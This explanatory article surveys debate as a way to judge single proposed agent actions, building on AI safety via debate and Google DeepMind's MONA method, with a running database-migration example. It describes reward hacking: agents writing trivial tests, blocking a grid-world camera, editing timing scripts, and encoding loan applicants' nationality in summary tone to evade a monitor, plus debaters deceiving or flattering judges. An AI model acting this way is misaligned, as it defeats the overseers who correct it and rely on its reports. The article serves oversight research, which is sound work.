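# Debate over the merits of a single proposed agent action

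## What is a debate over a single action, and where did the idea come from?

A debate over a single action is a way to help an overseer judge what an AI agent proposes to do. One AI system (the defender) argues for the action, another (the critic) looks for flaws in it, and a judge, who may be a person or another model, gives a verdict that sets the agent's reward. Debate is part of scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems whose work they could not assess alone.

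In most research on debate, the debaters argue over whether an answer to a question is right. An action differs from an answer because it changes something and further actions follow it. The idea of debating actions goes back to a 2018 paper from the AI company OpenAI. It came up again in 2025, in a discussion of a Google DeepMind method that trains agents to be short-sighted.

### A reward for every step

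In reinforcement learning, the system being trained, here called the acting agent, observes a situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Training then adjusts the agent to make highly rewarded actions more likely. In a long task, the designers can give one reward at the end or a separate reward for each action, called a step reward. An action, or step, can be a single command or a long stretch of work.

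Suppose an online shop asks an agent to speed up a slow database query that lists a customer's past orders. The agent measures the query and proposes, as one action, a migration script that copies the whole table of orders into a new arrangement and then deletes the old table. Someone has to decide what reward this proposal deserves. An engineer who knows the database might quickly see whether the script is sound. A manager could see that the query should get faster, but would probably not notice that the script would lose a few hundred orders.

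Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, group tasks by how well a person can perform or judge them. A person can demonstrate some tasks, which the system can then learn by imitation. There are other tasks that a person cannot perform but can recognise when done well, such as a simulated robot's backflip. A third group consists of behaviours with flaws too subtle for a person to find, even with the behaviour in full view. A second AI system could point out these flaws, but its criticism may itself be mistaken, and then someone has to point out that mistake. Debate lets two systems keep answering each other's criticisms until the judge knows enough to decide.

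The actions that are hardest to judge already occur in games. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the 2016 match in which AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, beat the grandmaster Lee Sedol. Top players first took AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game for a blunder, and saw that it was brilliant only after the game. An overseer who had to score the move on sight would have given it a low score. This does no harm in Go, because the rules define winning exactly. But when the reward only approximates what people want, a baffling action may be a discovery or a bad action that happens to earn a high reward, and the overseer cannot reliably tell which.

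### The debate game

In the basic game in the 2018 paper, both debaters see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "choose whoever said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, meaning one debater's win is the other's loss, and training pushes each to maximize its own chance of winning. The debaters can learn by playing against copies of themselves (self-play), as the strongest Go and chess programs have.

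Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting. Where the claim holds, a debater that lies is likely to be exposed and lose, so the best strategy for both sides should be to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. If it fails, the same training rewards whichever debater lies better. The claim can fail when a debater makes an obfuscated argument, which contains a fatal error that neither the opponent nor the judge can feasibly locate.

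A comparison with complexity theory shows what the opponent adds. Let the judge be a fast algorithm $H$ that outputs 1 for yes and 0 for no. With a single AI system that supplies an argument $x$ for a claim $q$, the judge can accept only what it can check from that argument:

$$\exists x:\ H(q,x)=1$$

With an opponent who may reply $y$, the condition for a yes becomes

$$\exists x\ \forall y:\ H(q,x,y)=1$$

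so the argument must survive every possible reply. Each further round adds another quantifier. If the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the size of the question, perfect debaters can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The judge still does only a polynomial amount of work. Without an opponent the same judge reaches only NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to check.

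Suppose the question is how many prime numbers lie below some enormous number. One debater states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half is false too. The opponent names that half, the first debater splits it again, and so on until the dispute concerns a single number, which the judge tests for primality. Apart from that test, the judge only has to add and subtract. The opponent has the harder job because it must know which half has the false count at every split. Irving and colleagues offer all this as an analogy and do not expect trained systems to reach the theoretical limit.

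A debate therefore gives the judge evidence only if the losing side argued well. The alignment researcher Beth Barnes made this point about debates over answers in an interview with Filan (2021). She said that a transcript in which one debater seems to win is evidence for that debater's answer, assuming the opponent raised the relevant criticisms. The same condition applies to debates over actions. If the critic argues poorly, the judge may approve a migration that loses the shop's orders.

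### From answers to actions

Irving and colleagues describe debates about "a question or proposed action" in their abstract. They develop the question case first and return to actions in section 2.3, which lists ways to make the simple game more realistic. When a system acts in an environment, for instance by operating a robot, it must take each action before it can compute the next, so "we need one debate per action". The debates are used in training, and the system can act without them afterward. The debaters might remember earlier debates, but Irving and colleagues argue that this does not change optimal play because each game is zero-sum.

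"AI safety via debate" discusses actions in only a few lines and leaves the matter to future work. Its one experiment tests debate over an answer rather than an action. Two debaters argued over which handwritten digit was in an image, revealing pixels to a classifier that acted as the judge. With six pixels revealed, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

Their best illustration of a judge assessing a move is again Go. Suppose AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo, proposes a move that a novice cannot evaluate. A second copy of AlphaZero can show the best countermove, the first copy can answer it, and the two can play to the end, where the novice only has to count the score. Whether the proposed move was right depends on the whole tree of possible continuations, which is far too large for anyone to inspect. One game between strong players follows a single path through that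 tree, but because each player picked the most damaging reply it could find, the result is evidence about the other paths.

Go is a kind example. Its rules bring every line of play to an end that a beginner can score, and nothing comparable ends an argument about a database. There the debaters have to steer towards some statement that the judge can check. In the invented case of the migration, a debate of four statements might run as follows:

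1. The defender argues that the query is slow because each customer's orders lie scattered across the table. The new arrangement keeps them together and should cut the query from eight seconds to less than one.
2. The critic objects that the copying takes an hour. Orders that customers place during that hour will go into the old table and vanish when the script deletes it.
3. The defender points to a trigger in the script, a rule that makes the database write every new order into the new table as well.
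4. The critic replies that the trigger covers new orders only. If a customer cancels an order that the script has already copied, the new table will still list it as active.

The judge settles this by reading the few lines that define the trigger and checking whether they mention changes to existing orders. If they do not, and nothing else in the script handles such changes, the judge rules against the migration and the step reward is low. The judge has not reviewed the whole script and may not be able to.

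A judge who stopped after the third statement would have approved the action. Irving and colleagues discuss this danger using a debate about holiday destinations. Their rule is that the debate ends when one debater sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind and resigns, even if the judge felt ready to decide earlier. The four statements also deliberately leave out a lot, such as whether the server has room for two copies of the table, or whether an index (a lookup structure beside the table) would have fixed the query at no risk. A strong critic spends its turns on the objection most likely to win, so the judge can assume the objections it left out are weaker, but not if the critic is weak.

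### Short-sighted training and the problem it leaves

The 2018 paper leaves open how the agent should learn from a verdict on one action when many more actions follow. Google DeepMind's method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), is one answer. It targets reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way that its designers would reject if they understood it. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish single-step from multi-step reward hacking. In the single-step kind, the agent receives a high reward for one undesired action. In the multi-step kind, it follows an undesired strategy over several steps and earns a high total reward that depends on at least two of those steps, none of which is enough alone.

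If the overseer looked only at speed, the database agent could carry out a single-step hack by proposing a migration that quietly drops all orders older than a year to make the query fast. In a multi-step hack, the agent might first edit the script that times the query so that the script reads a saved result, then propose a migration that does nothing but appears to make the query much faster.

Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages the second scheme. In state $s_i$ it favours the action $a_i$ that maximizes the current reward plus the expected sum of later ones,

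$$r(s_i,a_i)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Big]$$

where $T$ is the last step and the discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. The edit to the timing script earns nothing in itself, but it raises the reward of the migration that follows, and the sum passes credit back to it. MONA removes the sum. The agent learns to maximize only

$$r^{I}(s_i,a_i)+r^{A}(s_i,a_i)$$

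Here $r^{I}$ is the instantaneous reward for the action and $r^{A}$ is the non-myopic approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing how the action turned out. The optimization is short-sighted, so any foresight the agent acquires from the reward comes from the overseer's judgement.

Under this objective, the overseer judges the edit to the timing script by how it looks when the agent makes it. If the overseer sees no use in the edit, it earns no approval, and the later reward does not reinforce it. The overseer does not have to discover the trick. Farquhar and colleagues state this as a theorem: at step $i$, a MONA agent has an incentive to control the current state and the two current rewards, but no later state or reward, whereas an ordinary agent has an incentive to control them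 all.

They tested this on actions, without debate. In one of their three environments, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. The tests earned reward for being valid and correct, but not for covering the problem well. The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning wrote correct but trivial tests, and code to pass them. It earned a high measured reward but did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The agent trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward but did better on the separate tests.

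The theorem does not rule out single-step reward hacking, in which the agent can still gain by making its current action look better to the overseer than it is. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah report a small case from the same programming environment in *MONA*, a blog post about the paper. The agent sometimes wrote a function with a long chain of if-else statements, one for each test, instead of a general solution. A penalty on long functions removed the benefit of doing this. To address single-step reward hacking, the paper recommends combining MONA with scalable oversight, of which debate is one form.

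The blog post justifies exchanging one problem for the other with two assumptions. Single actions should be easier to evaluate than long plans, since they give the agent fewer ways to tamper with the evaluation and fewer chances to reach situations that no human has seen. Single-step hacks should also be less dangerous, because designers can choose steps small enough to limit the damage. Both assumptions are plausible, but they are supported by argument rather than measurement. The second is harder to defend for the migration, where a single approved script can destroy a table.

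Farquhar and colleagues also let the agent explain its action before the overseer decides whether to approve it, but they warn that this can make single-step hacking more likely. The agent can use its explanation to persuade the overseer if nobody answers it, and debate adds someone who does.

### Three models for each action

The explicit proposal to put a debate inside MONA comes from a comment under the blog post, also archived in *All of Daniel Kokotajlo's Comments + Replies*. In it, Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts of AI progress, asked what the method would look like for a general-purpose agent that uses a computer. He imagined a supervising process that never sees the consequences of an action and can only reason about whether it will turn out well. For each basic action, three models, "for, against, and judge", would debate how good the action is in its context, using about 10,000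 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning in total. The judge's evaluation would directly determine the agent's reward. The acting agent is separate from the debaters, unlike in the 2018 game, where the debaters propose the answers themselves.

In the same comment, Kokotajlo raised the main objection, that such training might teach the agent to produce actions that look good to the judge but accomplish nothing.

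Rohin Shah, the senior author of the MONA paper, called the setup reasonable but did not expect that failure from an agent as weak as the one Kokotajlo seemed to have in mind. His example was an agent that books a restaurant table. An inattentive overseer might approve a click on the menu link, but the agent should then go back, and the overseer, who can see the history, should not make the same mistake twice in a row. The agent would be somewhat inefficient but not useless. Shah thought the debate was unnecessary at that level of ability, and that an ordinary human overseer or perhaps a language model would be enough.

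His answer still allows for debate when agents are more capable or their work is too long to read. Another participant in the thread, who had independently arrived at a similar design, argued for it because of the length problem. In that version, a person compares two possible next steps in an agent's written reasoning, and debaters argue over which is better. The person needs their help because the reasoning may be far too long for anyone to read. A debater could point out, for instance, that a step that sounds insightful only rephrases a sentence from 50,000 tokens earlier.

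The same participant thought it was clearly easier for an AI system to win undeserved approval for the result of a weeks-long task than for one step of it. This is a reason to reward steps rather than outcomes, but it does not show that a debate makes the judge of a step reliable. The participant acknowledged this, saying that with a capable enough system or a long enough record, the human might become so confused that the feedback no longer had anything to do with getting the task done.

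## What counts as one action, and what may the judge know of its consequences?

A judge can't tell whether an action is good without knowing how much behaviour counts as the action, who carries on afterwards, and what evidence about the consequences the debaters may use. In the shop's database migration, almost any judge would approve the command that creates an empty new table, but a judge assessing the whole script has to notice that nothing handles cancelled orders. A half-finished migration is a good start if a careful engineer takes over, but a hazard if the next worker deletes the old table at once. The judge's task is also very different if someone may run the script first and report what happened.

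Designers have to settle what counts as one action and what the judge may know of its consequences before the debate starts. Otherwise the defender and the critic can each be right about a different question.

### How large should a step be?

Most environments have a natural unit of action, such as one turn of dialogue or one web request. Farquhar and colleagues say that a step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from the environment that it could react to. By this definition, a 200-line script submitted all at once is one step. If the agent types the same 200 commands one at a time and reads the output after each, it takes 200 steps.

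Farquhar and colleagues set two upper limits on the size of a step. It should be safely smaller than one in which the agent could do unacceptable harm, and no larger than "the largest unit that" the system's designers "can evaluate accurately". For a weak agent, both limits may allow quite long steps. For a strongly superhuman one, they expect that the harm limit may be tight and that nobody will know exactly where it lies. The migration script exceeds both limits when the overseer is the shop's manager. Making the deletion of the old table a separate step would help, because the judge could then refuse it until someone had compared the two tables.

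Very small steps also have drawbacks. In the comments under the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues, Shah told Kokotajlo that if his basic actions were about 10 tokens long, roughly "click this button", he should use much larger steps, with perhaps 100 such actions in each. Kokotajlo's figures give one reason to agree. He imagined an agent taking a trillion basic actions, or 10 trillion tokens in all. A 10,000-token debate about each action would add up to 10 quadrillion tokens, a thousand times as much text as the agent itself produced. With 100 actions to a step and debates of the same length, the debates would produce ten times as much text as the agent. A single click also gives debaters little to argue about, since its merit depends almost entirely on the plan it belongs to.

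Larger steps of this kind don't quite fit the definition, though. An agent that looks at the screen after every click is reacting to its environment, so 100 clicks with one reward amount to 100 steps that training optimizes together. Farquhar and colleagues treat choosing a step size as closely related to choosing an optimization horizon, the number of steps over which training adds up rewards. They also suspect that a sequence in which the agent reacts many times is harder to evaluate than a single step of the same length, because the sequence can branch at each reaction.

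They tested how the horizon affects an agent's actions, without debate, in a small grid world called Camera Dropbox. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but an agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push in both boxes and collect the reward twice. With a horizon of one step, the agent did not learn to do this. With longer horizons, it became better at the task and more likely to cheat. In a modified version, the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before cheating appeared.

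Farquhar and colleagues conclude that designers can safely use larger steps when the hack they fear is more complicated. But they will not know how complicated the simplest hack is, so they have to guess conservatively.

### How missed errors add up

Smaller steps should each be easier to judge, but there are more of them. Suppose an agent proposes $n$ bad steps in the course of a task, and the judge misses each one with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that at least one gets through is

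$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p=0.001$, the chance of approving at least one is about 10% for 100 bad steps and 63% for 1,000. A judge who catches 999 of every 1,000 bad steps will probably still approve one in a long enough task.

The same formula shows how much accuracy a designer can give up for larger steps. If the 1,000 bad steps become ten steps of 100 commands each, the chance of at least one miss is again 63% when the judge misses each large step about 9.5% of the time. Larger steps therefore make a miss less likely if the judge's miss rate is below 9.5%, which seems easy to achieve. But each miss now lets through 100 bad commands instead of one, and if one of them deletes a table, counting misses understates the damage.

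Independence is a strong assumption. If a single blind spot caused every error, the judge would miss all 1,000 bad steps or none, and the chance of any miss would stay at 0.1%, though the expected number of misses would still be one. Training rewards whatever the judge approves, so an agent that stumbles on a kind of bad step the judge overlooks will produce more steps of that kind, and $p$ will rise.

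How much a miss matters depends on how soon someone can correct the agent. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) analyse this for an AI research agent inside an AI company in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. Their sketch, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, presents an argument rather than an experiment, and concerns debates over answers to research questions. They argue that debate training could at best limit the proportion of bad outputs, so they restrict it to low-stakes settings, where a few mistakes do little damage. A setting is low-stakes if $\rho k$ is small compared with everything at stake, where $\rho$ is the most harm any single decision can do and $k$ is the number of decisions before the next round of retraining. Given a perfect training objective, the total loss over $T$ decisions is then at most on the order of $\rho k\sqrt{T}$.

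Applied to actions, this condition implies that taking smaller steps does not always help. Cutting each step into 100 parts may divide $\rho$ by 100, but if retraining happens once a day, the agent also takes 100 times as many steps between rounds, so $\rho k$ is unchanged. Smaller steps help if the judge is more accurate about them, or if retraining also becomes more frequent. They don't help if a single command does all the harm, as when a script deletes a table.

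A harmful plan can also consist of steps that each look harmless. The migration could be split into five steps: create the new table, copy the orders, add the trigger for new orders, point the shop's website at the new table, and delete the old one. An engineer doing the job properly would take the same five steps. The fault is something the third step leaves out, and the fifth step makes it permanent. The critic can still object at the fifth step if the judge sees the history and lets the critic argue from it. In a longer task, the omission might have happened thousands of steps earlier.

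MONA removes one source of such plans, because no later reward reinforces the early steps, but it does not rule them out. In their blog post, Farquhar and colleagues concede that each step toward a multi-step hack might also be the one that seems best to people. An agent might also reason about its own situation and choose an action that commits its future selves to a course it prefers. Training would not reward it for this, but might still select the sort of agent that does it. In the paper's appendix, Farquhar and colleagues reply that finding a hack by accident is much less dangerous than searching for one. That is reasonable for accidents, but it doesn't address an agent that plans on its own initiative.

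### Who finishes the task?

The prospects that non-myopic approval estimates depend on who does the rest of the task. Farquhar and colleagues make this explicit in their theoretical results, where they define one kind of approval as

$$r^A(s_i,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[v_\pi(s_{i+1})\big]$$

Here $s_{i+1}$ is the state after the action, and $v_\pi$ is the expected total reward from that state if a policy $\pi$ (a rule for choosing actions) chooses every later action. If $\pi$ is the best possible policy, an agent trained perfectly on this approval is optimal too. If $\pi$ is a human expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert, because it picks the action that would be best if the expert chose all the later ones. Both results measure success by the environment's reward, so where that reward is faulty, the "optimal" policy includes exploiting the fault.

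In practice nobody has the exact value function, so an overseer has to estimate it. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to do this, roughly from safest to least safe. They don't discuss debate in this context, but each way would give the debaters something different to argue about. The last column below shows what that would be for an action that copies the shop's orders into a new table and leaves the old one in place.

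| How the overseer arrives at the approval | Who finishes the task | What the debaters would argue about |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts how they would complete the task themselves | The overseer, in a prediction | Whether this overseer could complete the migration from here |
| Predicts how useful the action is, without seeing what the agent does next | The agent, in a prediction | What the agent could do with the new table, and what might go wrong |
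| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market | Whoever the predictor has in mind | Whether the forecast is right, and whether the overseer should want what it describes |
| Completes the task in an accurate simulator or for real, and uses the resulting reward | The overseer, in fact | Whether the action steered the overseer towards a bad result |
| Has the AI system complete the task in a simulator | The AI system, in a simulation | Whether the simulated shop resembles the real one |
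| Lets the task run to its end in the real environment and calculates the reward as ordinary reinforcement learning would | The agent, in fact | Whether the measured speed means that the migration worked |

If the manager is the overseer, the copying gets little approval under the first way, since the manager could not do anything useful with the new table. Farquhar and colleagues think this way is probably too conservative, because people can often evaluate a plan they could not have produced or carried out. They expect the second way to be right in many cases, and used it in their main experiments.

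The second way, however, leaves unclear what the debaters should assume the agent will do next. The critic might say that the agent is careless and will delete the old table, while the defender might say that it will check for cancelled orders first. They can't settle this by watching the agent, because the approval must not depend on what it goes on to do. The designers could tell both sides to assume that a competent agent will continue the work, but then the agent can earn approval for leaving work in a state that only a better agent could complete safely. If both sides instead assume that the agent will continue with its current abilities, approval for the same action will change as training proceeds. Kokotajlo's sketch leaves this choice open.

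In the last three ways, somebody finishes the task, so the debaters no longer need to predict anything and can only argue about what the result means. The last way gives the agent the same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning, which removes MONA's protection however good the debate is.

### What happens when outcomes leak into approval

Farquhar and colleagues found that the protection can disappear well before that extreme. Their evidence is a task called Loan Applications, which concerns actions but involves no debate. The agent, again Gemini 1.5 Flash, reads an invented application for a $5,000 loan. Its first action is to write a summary that leaves out the applicant's nationality. Its second is to accept or reject the application after reading only the summary. Another copy of the model checks the summary and reduces the reward if it mentions nationality, even indirectly.

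The researchers built the data to give the agent an incentive to use nationality. The correct decision was always to lend to Welsh applicants and refuse English ones, and it agreed with the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most $0.7-0.3=0.4$.

Ordinary reinforcement learning produced an agent that beat this limit and almost never triggered the monitor. The agent encoded each applicant's nationality in the tone of its summaries. One applicant was a teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. When she was listed as Welsh, the summary was favorable and cited her very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only her nationality to English, the summary was unfavorable and cited her very little disposable income. Changing nationalities across the data sharply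 reduced the agent's reward, which confirms that its decisions depended on them. The agent trained with MONA scored close to 0.4, and changing the nationalities had little effect on its score.

Farquhar and colleagues then replaced the model's rating of the summary with a different form of approval. They had a frozen model, one that training no longer changes, use the summary to make the loan decision, and the reward for that decision became the summary's approval. The hacking returned, even though training was still myopic and the agent had no future self to cooperate with. The agent learned to write summaries that did not mention nationality but whose tone led the frozen model to use it.

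A further test shows why the frozen model was so easy to use. It compared the agent's decisions with a frozen model's on summaries from different stages of ordinary reinforcement learning. Early in training, the frozen model did nearly as well as the agent, so the tone of the summaries worked on an untrained reader. A successor can therefore complete a hack without having learned a private code. Later the agent did much better, which suggests that it had developed signals it could read better than the frozen model could.

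Some true and relevant evidence therefore has to stay out of the debate. Suppose the defender of a summary could truthfully report that a frozen model had read it and reached the correct decision. A judge would probably find that persuasive, and the agent would then have the same incentive to slant its summaries as in the experiment.

According to the blog post, approval may rest on the agent's explanation, a large forecasting exercise, a language model's assessment or thousands of hours of human research, but not on rewards worked out backwards from actual outcomes. Prediction markets are also allowed, though the paper treats them more cautiously. In the loan task, traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward, and never mention that the overseer would object. The overseer would then reward the hack without understanding it.

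Debaters could do the same if they argue about the wrong question. An honest critic who is asked whether a summary will lead to a high reward has to concede that it will. If the question is instead whether the overseer would accept how the summary gets that reward, the critic can point to the loaded phrases and has a reason to report the hack. No one has tested whether critics would find the hack.

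Outcomes can also influence approval through the approver's training. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tested this in the grid world with the camera by training two classifiers on records of past behaviour. One predicted whether an action would belong to the intended behaviour, and the other whether it would belong to the hack. The difference between their outputs was used as the approval. In his best run, the agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% in the original results with exact approval.

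These figures are weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe. Heath's best run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and he attributes the poor performance to too little optimization. An agent that has barely learned the task has had little chance to learn the hack. His second classifier also depended on someone having labelled the hack, which an overseer who can't recognise hacks could not do.

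Showing the judge outcomes could help it catch sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Farquhar and colleagues cite work by Liang and colleagues, who counter sycophancy by showing human raters simulated outcomes. A rater who sees that flattering advice turned out badly is harder to fool. Farquhar and colleagues would still withhold outcomes and leave single-step hacks, including sycophancy, to methods such as scalable oversight. Debate would then have to catch these hacks from argument alone, even where seeing the outcome might have made them easier to catch.

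### May the judge see the next state?

Shah proposed a small exception in the same comment thread. For agents that use a computer, he would let the overseer see the state immediately after the action. He thought this seemed safe and should prevent some silly mistakes. For instance, an overseer who had approved a click on the wrong link would see the wrong page come up.

The proof of the paper's theorem allows approval to depend on the state that an action produces, although the paper appears to rule this out by saying that approval should not depend on direct observation of an action's consequences. In the diagram behind the proof, one arrow runs from the action to the state it produces, and another from that state to the approval. No arrow runs from later states to the current approval. If the agent produces a misleading next state to win approval, it does so in one action, and MONA was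 never meant to prevent single-step hacking. Letting approval depend on the next state therefore does not bring back multi-step hacking.

How much the judge learns from the next state depends on the size of the step. After a single command, the next state might be an error message. After the whole migration, run on a copy of the database, it might be a count of the rows in each table. The counts would match and reassure the judge, even though some cancelled orders were still marked as active. If the step is large enough for the agent to edit the timing script, run an empty migration and time the query, the next state contains a false measurement. The edit would have earned no approval as a separate step, but as part of one large step it counts towards the reward, so a multi-step hack has become a single-step one.

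"Immediately after" is also vague when an action has effects beyond the computer screen. After the agent sends an email, the next state could be the message in the outbox or the reply that arrives the following day. The frozen-model experiment suggests a stricter test than elapsed time, under which the judge may see what follows from the action only until someone else makes a decision. A customer who answers an email makes such a decision, and the agent can steer it, much as it steered the frozen model. So the judge could see the sent message and the error log, but not the reply. This test goes a little further than anything Farquhar and colleagues state, and it would exclude some harmless evidence.

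The judge also has to wait until the agent has acted. Waiting does little harm in training on a copy of the database, but in the live shop the table may already be gone. Another commenter suggested letting the overseer see the result and undo the action if it was a mistake, which works only where designers can build a way to undo it.

### Forecasts that depend on chance

If later outcomes are kept out of the debate, the debaters have only forecasts to argue from, and debate has a particular weakness with forecasts. Irving and colleagues show that the halving procedure from the prime-number example also settles a dispute about a long simulation, as long as nothing in it is random. The debaters narrow the dispute to a single step, which the judge checks.

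This procedure breaks down when events are random. A dishonest debater can choose the outcomes of chance events so that every step is plausible but the final result is extremely improbable. Suppose the migration copies the orders in 20 batches, and each batch has a 70% chance of running without a customer's cancellation interfering. The defender forecasts that no cancellation will interfere with any batch. The critic objects, and the debaters repeatedly halve the disputed part of the forecast until only one batch is left, say batch 13. The judge finds it plausible that no cancellation interferes with that batch. But if the batches are independent, the chance that all 20 go smoothly is $0.7^{20}$, or less than one in a thousand. The forecast was nearly certain to be wrong, but the judge could not discover this by examining any single batch.

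In this example the critic could simply multiply the probabilities, if the rules allow an argument about the whole forecast. That is harder when events depend on one another in ways that neither the debaters nor the judge can state. Irving and colleagues consider several other repairs and are not satisfied with any of them:

- The question could fix the random numbers in advance, which makes the simulation deterministic again. But the debaters would have to learn to predict its exact course, and realistic systems probably could not, especially where small differences grow quickly.
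- An honest opponent could point to a quantity that develops implausibly. In the migration, about six of the 20 batches should have a cancellation, and the forecast has none. Irving and colleagues doubt that such a telltale quantity always exists.
- The opponent could offer a second forecast that is just as plausible and supports a different action. This would show that single forecasts can't settle the matter, but a dishonest critic could use it against perfectly reasonable forecasts too.

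The paper leaves the problem open. It discusses debate in general and reports no experiment on the problem, and Go, its model of a debate that works, involves no chance. But the problem applies directly to actions, because their value often depends on what customers, other people and servers happen to do next.

Even ordinary statistics make debates longer. If the debaters check a claimed average over a million past queries by halving the set in dispute each round, they need about 20 rounds to reach a single query. In each round they must also know the average of the disputed subset and describe that subset in terms the judge understands.

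## Who argues for and against, and should the acting agent defend its own choice?

In the migration debate, the defender argued for approving the script and the critic argued for rejecting it. Designers could instead let the critic agree with the defender, have the debaters argue for competing scripts, or let each debater decide what to argue. They also have to choose whether the defender is the agent that wrote the script. Training makes a model better at whatever earns it reward, so a role that rewards misleading the judge will tend to produce a model that is good at it.

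### Four ways to divide the roles

| Arrangement | What the debaters argue | When a debater wins |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned sides | One argues for the action, the other against it | The judge rules for its side |
| Proposer-critic debate | The proposer defends its action, and the critic agrees or disagrees | The verdict matches its stance, so both can win or both can lose |
| Two candidates | Each argues for a different next action | The judge prefers its action |
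| Free choice | Each takes any position, possibly the same one | The judge finds its statements truer and more useful |

Kokotajlo's proposal assigns three models the roles "for, against, and judge". After the agent proposes the migration, the designers tell one model to defend it and another to attack it. The two take turns, the judge approves or rejects the action, and one debater gains what the other loses. Since neither may change sides, one of them always has to argue for the wrong verdict. If the migration is sound, the model attacking it can win only by making a harmless script look dangerous.

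Some models are bad at defending a wrong choice. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes an experiment in which people who could not program judged which of two outputs a piece of code would produce, while language models argued for the right or the wrong one. The team dropped the project after two pilots, in large part because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus did not argue competently enough for wrong answers to easy questions. A half-hearted defence of a bad action would make the judge's work easier, but training that rewards wins would probably gradually remove the model's reluctance.

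A defender with a bad action also has little to lose. Irving and colleagues compare a losing debater to a Go player who is behind and starts a large fight, which worsens the expected score but raises the chance of winning. A losing debater might similarly make a wild claim that the judge might believe. Irving and colleagues suggest that the judge could give one debater a score between −1 and 1 and the other the negative of that score. Debaters would then have a reason to avoid gambles that lower their expected score.

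Proposer-critic debate doesn't require anyone to argue for a verdict it thinks is wrong. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested it on answers to programming and logic problems. The proposer writes a solution. Before either side speaks, the critic reads the solution and records whether it agrees. Both then speak in two rounds, without seeing the other's speech from the same round, and neither may switch positions. The judge then decides whether the solution is correct. For the migration, the agent would propose the script, and the critic would object only if it thought something was wrong.

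Elasky and colleagues did not train the debaters, so their experiments do not show what reward a critic should get for agreeing. If the critic wins whenever the judge shares its view, a critic that agrees with the proposer is rewarded for approval, just as the proposer is. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for acting honestly but rejected the idea, because nobody has a definition of honesty to start from and the debaters could collude on statements that sound consistent but are false.

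One untested remedy is to give the critic a reward of 0 for agreeing, 1 when the judge accepts its objection and −1 when the judge rejects it. The critic then gains nothing by agreeing to a bad action. But it will object only when it expects more than a 50% chance of success, and that threshold is too high when the action is a script that may destroy a table. Reducing the penalty for a failed objection to 0.25 lowers the threshold to 20%.

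When there are two candidate actions, the judge only has to decide which is better, not how good either one is. A short post by Stein-Perlman quotes Shah's description of such a procedure for any task, including acting as an agent. The AI system produces two possible outputs, and two debaters, usually copies of the same model, each argue for one of them. The debater the judge sides with receives 1 and the other receives −1. The designers then train the AI system to prefer the winning output. Shah hopes this gives the debaters an incentive to simply say which output is better.

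The participant in the MONA comment thread who wanted debates over an agent's reasoning proposed a similar arrangement. The debaters argue until one convinces a person, who can also see an intended solution. A judge model learns to imitate the person's decisions, and the debaters learn to convince the judge model. The participant also proposed that the person favour several small steps they can follow over a leap they don't understand to the same conclusion, even if the leap is correct.

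Advocates for two candidates have no reason to mention a flaw that both share. If the agent writes two migration scripts that both ignore cancelled orders, either debater could point this out, but the objection would hurt its own script as much as the other. The judge might pick the faster script, and the agent would learn from a comparison between two scripts that both lose data. Adding "leave the table as it is" as a candidate would help, because its advocate would gain by mentioning the cancelled orders.

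The 2018 game gives debaters the most freedom. In a debate over the migration, one could recommend approval and the other rejection, or both could recommend the same thing and compete to say more useful true things about it. Irving and colleagues defend this freedom by arguing that it gives no debater the job of fooling the judge. Designers don't know in advance what fooling the judge would involve, and they avoid deliberately training a model to deceive. The judge should also punish a misleading statement that the other debater exposes, even if exposing it doesn't answer the original question.

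But a debater that may choose its position will choose one that wins. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, points out that such a debater will give honest advice only if honesty is the strategy most likely to win. In the version he analyses, the second debater has less freedom than the first because it must defend the second most promising position, and so must argue for things it doesn't believe. This makes it hard to find a safety check that rules out deceptive models but still lets the second debater do its job.

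Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested which side models argue when they can choose. The debates were about subjective questions, many of which asked which of two actions a person should take. That makes them closer than most to debates over an agent's actions, though no agent carried anything out and the researchers did not train the debaters. To establish the views of four language models, the researchers asked each question several times and in different words, and kept the 145 questions on which all four were consistent. They then described a judge with opposing views and let a model pick its side. The models often abandoned their own view for the one the judge seemed to hold, but they rarely argued against their own view when given no description of the judge.

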